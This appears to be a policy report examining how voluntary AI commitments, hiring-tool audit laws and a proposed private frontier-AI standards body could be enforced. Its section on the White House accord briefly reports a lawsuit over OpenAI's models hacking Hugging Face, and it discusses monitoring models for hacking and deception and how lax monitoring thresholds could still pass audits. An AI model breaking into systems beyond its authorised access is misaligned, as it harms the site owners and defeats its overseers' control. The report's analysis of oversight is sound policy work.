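Suppose the hiring vendor obtains an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, tells customers that it tests every release for bias, and then stops testing to save time. The certifier can withdraw the certificate, a customer can end its contract, an insurer can refuse to pay, and a consumer-protection agency can act against the false claim. No regulator will fine the vendor just for departing from the standard, because the certificate was voluntary.

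### Four ways to punish a broken promise

Losing a certificate hurts a company most when it can't sell without one. DigiNotar, a Dutch company, issued the digital certificates that browsers use to confirm that a website is genuine. In 2011 an intruder used its systems to create hundreds of false certificates, and DigiNotar kept the break-in quiet for weeks. When this came out, the main browser makers stopped trusting its certificates, and DigiNotar was bankrupt within a month. By contrast, a hiring vendor that lost its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could still sell to any employer that didn't ask for one.

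Customers may hesitate to end a contract because they need the supplier. In 2019 US Customs and Border Protection learned that Perceptics, which made its licence-plate readers, had broken the agency's rules by copying images of travellers to its own network, and that hackers had stolen them. The agency suspended Perceptics from federal contracts but let it return within months.

Insurers can cancel a policy if the customer lied to get it. International Control Services, an American electronics manufacturer, told the insurer Travelers that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. After a ransomware attack, Travelers found that the company used it only for its firewall. Travelers sued in 2022, and the manufacturer agreed to give up the policy. An insurer covering AI could do the same to a vendor that falsely claimed to log every decision,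 but it would probably check only after a loss.

A voluntary promise can also become legally enforceable once a company advertises it. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, alleged that IntelliVision lacked the evidence to advertise its face-recognition software as free of gender and racial bias. IntelliVision settled without paying a fine and agreed not to make such claims unless it had tested them properly. Such cases give companies a reason to be truthful, but also a reason to be vague, because it is much harder to prove that a company broke a promise to "take fairness seriously" than a promise to test for bias before every release.

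A firm can't be penalized until somebody discovers the breach. The available penalties also depend on who wants to impose them. Card brands could fine banks, and unions could take clothing brands to arbitration, because their contracts gave them those rights. Few employers could get a similar contract from an AI vendor.

### What 16 companies did after their 2023 pledges

Some AI baselines are only public promises. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including testing models for danger, protecting model weights and marking AI-generated images. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, then searched for documents each company had published before the end of 2024 showing that it had kept them.

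The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. All 16 companies had described what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public safety information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models.

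Eight of the companies received all four points for marking AI-generated content because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. Without those points, the average would have been 50 per cent.

A company with a low score may still have kept its promise, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. This doesn't prove that the pledge changed anything, since the members may already have been doing much of the work before they signed.

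Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed in 75.6 per cent of cases, compared with 89.4 per cent in the 2025 transparency index. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments, such as a general promise to work on "advancing privacy". A sanction for breaking a promise would be hard to defend if two people who have read the same documents can't agree on whether the company kept it.

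Nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept their commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments, directed at the companies they suit, and suggest that each company report what it has done six months after signing. These reports would cost little, but companies would still be reporting on themselves.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Meta had refused to sign the EU's code of practice, while Microsoft and Amazon, which did sign it, are not among the six companies in the accord. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes text that includes the accord's four "layers", and Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'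 Safety Accord* (2026) summarises them.

| Layer | What the company promises | What it can decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models in training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to keep them from hacking other systems | How dangerous a model must be before the company holds it back |
| Internal checks | To "empower an internal team" to confirm that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Whether the team also works on products |
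| Outside checks | To have an "independent external auditor or evaluator" assess whether the controls work as intended | Whom to hire, what to show them and whether to publish the results |
| Board oversight | To have an independent committee of directors receive the reports and make sure that staff fix any problems | How soon they must fix them |

These promises are easier to check than most from 2023. A journalist can ask each company to name its auditor and the directors on its committee. But the auditor checks whether the controls work as the company intended. If a company sets its monitoring software to raise an alarm only after a model has tried to break into 50 outside systems, an auditor could truthfully report that the software works.

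The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". He told reporters that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors. Duball noted that he did not mention the FTC. The FTC is the agency most likely to act if a company advertised audits that never took place.

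Courts may provide some pressure. OpenAI faces a class action over its models' hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Duball, the plaintiffs rely on a California computer fraud law, which applied to OpenAI before it signed the accord. A company could therefore lose such a case even if it kept every promise in the accord, and breaking all of them might never lead to a lawsuit.

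People disagree less about the accord's content than about what should come next. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions unanswered, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic described it as a start. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, treated it as if the work were finished.

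The text acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. If they also adopted the idea of reporting after six months, the first reports would be due in late March 2027.

### A law that few employers visibly follow

New York City's Local Law 144 has requirements similar to those of a voluntary baseline for hiring tools, but the city can impose fines. Since July 2023, an employer may use software to score or select candidates only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also notify candidates and publish a summary of the audit. According to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), the summary gives the source of the data and an impact ratio for each group. If a tool selects 10 per cent of men and 6 per cent of women, the ratio for women is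 0.6, but the law does not require the employer to act on that difference.

In a 2024 study called *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues tested compliance from the applicant's side by having 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, or 4.6 per cent, and notices from 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) gives a similarly low total of 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

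The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. The rules issued with the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiter spends seven seconds confirming each ranking could claim that the recruiter makes the decision and that no audit is necessary. Applicants can't tell from the website whether an employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

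New York City can ask companies for records, so it should be able to tell which ones break Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found 17 potential cases, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

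These were potential cases, and the law's unclear scope may explain some of the difference. But the auditors also found more basic failings. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools, and most of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective". Relying on complaints was bound to work badly, since rejected applicants rarely know that software scored them.

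Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. Employers may therefore face more inspections than in the law's first two years.

### Expected fines and the cost of an audit

The law's fines can add up because each day an employer uses an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation. The first violation costs up to $500, and each later one costs between $500 and $1,500. An employer that used an unaudited tool on 250 working days in a year could owe $500 for the first day and $1,500 for each of the other 249, or $374,000 in total.

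Whether an audit is worth the money depends on the chance of paying that fine. Assume that an audit costs $20,000, that 5,000 employers in the city need one, and that the department picks 32 of them at random each year. Assume also that it catches one of every 17 violators it examines, roughly its record in the Comptroller's review. The fines and that record are real, but the other figures are invented for illustration.

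| Enforcement | Chance of a fine in a year | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|
| 32 reviews, one violator in 17 caught | 0.04% | $141 |
| 32 reviews, every violator caught | 0.64% | $2,394 |
| 268 reviews, every violator caught | 5.4% | $20,046 |

On these assumptions, an employer that cares only about money will skip the audit unless the city inspects far more often and more effectively. The maximum fine is already large enough, if the city imposes it. If inspectors give first-time offenders only a single $500 penalty, a $20,000 audit would not be worthwhile even for an employer that was certain to be caught.

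Sharing an audit can make compliance cheaper than the expected fine, even when inspections are rare. The city's rules let employers rely on an audit that pools data from several of them, as long as each contributes its own data or has never used the tool before. If the hiring vendor's 300 customers split the $20,000, each would pay $67, less than the expected fine of $141 under the weakest enforcement in the table. But an average across 300 employers could hide very bad results at one of them.

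The audit fee may also be smaller than the cost of a lawsuit. An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.6 for women gives rejected women evidence for a discrimination lawsuit. A careful lawyer might well prefer to publish nothing and accept a small risk of a fine. The city could reduce this problem by letting employers report their results to the department confidentially, but applicants would then know even less than they do now.

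### A FINRA for advanced AI

New York would struggle to inspect thousands of employers, but only a handful of companies develop the most advanced models, and one well-staffed organisation could examine them all. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed an American standards body for this purpose in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He runs Google DeepMind, so the body would examine his own company.

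Under the proposal, developers would share a model with the body up to 30 days before release. The body's staff would test it for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception. The tests would change often, perhaps every quarter, and the body would eventually write its own secret ones so that developers could not train their models to pass. Participation would be voluntary at first, but once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development.

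Hassabis took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as a model. FINRA is a private organisation, but it can expel American brokers from their industry because the law backs it. Brokers that deal with the public must join it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can hear appeals against its penalties.

In July the White House was considering a proposal to put an AI body under the SEC, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). The SEC is an odd choice for overseeing tests of biological risk. But Fortune explains that no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them, so choosing another agency would probably have required a new law.

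The government part of the plan then fell through. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, cited an article in The Information reporting that a draft executive order had failed to win enough support inside the administration and that the three companies had decided to set up a body without federal oversight, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI had confirmed on 15 September that the three were working together. Later that month they were considering candidates for chief executive and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

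| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The three companies' plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for brokers that deal with the public | Voluntary, with compulsory tests later | Voluntary |
| Government supervision | SEC | Federal oversight | None |
| Money | Mostly from the industry | Mostly from the industry | Not announced by late September |
| Penalty | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Eventually, no access to the American market | Not announced by late September |

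The companies' plan therefore has neither of the features that make FINRA's penalties work. If the new authority expelled a developer for hiding a dangerous test result, the developer could still release its model the next day. Expulsion would hurt only if others acted on it, for example if federal agencies bought AI only from members or insurers refused to cover non-members.

The authority could still be useful without penalties. According to Stan, its standards would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the approval of outside auditors. The White House accord requires an auditor but does not define who qualifies, so a shared definition would fill a gap. However, the companies would then control the organisation that approves their own auditors. An auditor that wanted to keep its approval might be reluctant to fail one of the founding companies.

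### Safety body or cartel

Hassabis's original idea had wide support in the industry. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft were among those who praised it, according to Peers in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis largely agreed. All three favoured outside testing before release and a single American system instead of different rules in every state, and all three saw urgent risks to national security.

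Supporters say the industry should be involved because testing a leading model takes scarce experts and a lot of computing power, and the developers have both. Hassabis argues that industry money would let the body compete for staff and run large-scale tests. A body that can revise its tests every quarter should also keep up with AI better than a standards committee that needs three years for one document.

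Smaller companies are less enthusiastic. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) described their unease in August, after the largest developers met officials at the White House to discuss a voluntary framework. In September Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, quotes Gomez as accepting that AI needs guardrails, but he objected to who writes them and whose interests they protect.

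Cohere competes with the three companies and would benefit if customers distrusted them, but the concern is reasonable. An agreement to delay new models might prevent a disaster. It would also save the companies the expense of competing with one another, and customers could pay more for older products. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which motive mattered more.

Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which protects start-ups from the cost of the tests. But a start-up that reaches the frontier would lose the exemption and have to pass tests that its rivals helped to write. Large customers might also start to require the authority's approval, and an exempt company could lose sales for lack of it.

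Government supervision would help a private AI authority with enforcement and with its exposure to competition law. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled against a North Carolina dental board that had driven cheaper teeth-whitening businesses out of the state. Practising dentists controlled the board, and the court held that it was not immune from competition law unless the state actively supervised it. A private AI authority with no official supervision would have an even weaker claim to immunity, so its lawyers might advise against the strict penalties and coordinated slowdowns that could make it effective.

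### How to keep the developers from controlling it

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) sets out how such a body could remain independent. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, two of them former government AI officials, wrote it for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. FINRA guards against industry control with a board on which public governors outnumber those from the industry. Nguyen and colleagues consider this insufficient because public members can develop conflicts of interest over time.

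They would instead separate three jobs. Organisations without industry funding would write the standards that define a safe model. The industry would pay for shared testing equipment and software. Independent institutions would run the tests, with experts on national security alongside experts on civil rights. A developer could therefore pay for the computers that test its model without a say in what counts as a pass.

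Developers would make a single commitment, lasting several years, to fund the body and let evaluators examine their models, including ones they use only internally. At present, a developer can grant access for one release and refuse it for the next. An evaluator that needs the developer's permission therefore has a reason to write a gentle report, even if the developer pays it nothing.

Nguyen and colleagues think the science of testing is too immature to support definitive certificates, so they would have the evaluation body describe its early results as provisional. They would certify how a developer tests and monitors its models over time, rather than a result for one version. They also want seats for allied governments and public-interest groups. Classified findings would need secure handling, because a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies.

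This design would make the tests more trustworthy, but none of the recommendations deals with penalties. Nguyen and colleagues started from a body that worked with the government and could eventually keep a model off the American market. The three companies later dropped government oversight from their plan. It is also unclear who would supply the non-industry money. Charitable foundations could pay for a few experts to write standards, but a government is the more obvious source of steady funding.

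### Bills on independent verification

Congress could make outside audits compulsory. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, prepared a discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), dated 2 June 2026. It would create licensed "independent verification organizations" to audit developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $50 million. Like an accountant, a licensed auditor could lose its license as well as its clients.

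The auditors would check whether a developer complied with the draft act and judge whether the developer's safety measures were adequate. The second task goes further than the White House accord. A developer whose controls were weak but worked as intended could pass an audit under the accord but fail one under the draft act.

A discussion draft comes before lawmakers formally introduce a bill. According to Duball, Congress was at an impasse over AI legislation at the end of September, and Trump continued to oppose such legislation. State lawmakers have also found the subject difficult. California's legislature removed an independent audit requirement from its frontier-AI act before passing it in 2025.

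If Congress takes up the draft, it will need to examine the definition of adequate safety. Safety measures would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a developer predicts $20 billion in benefits from a model that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model would pass. The auditor would have to decide whether to believe the $20 billion estimate and whether the chance of disaster was really 1 per cent. At 3 per cent, the expected damage would be $30 billion and the model would fail.
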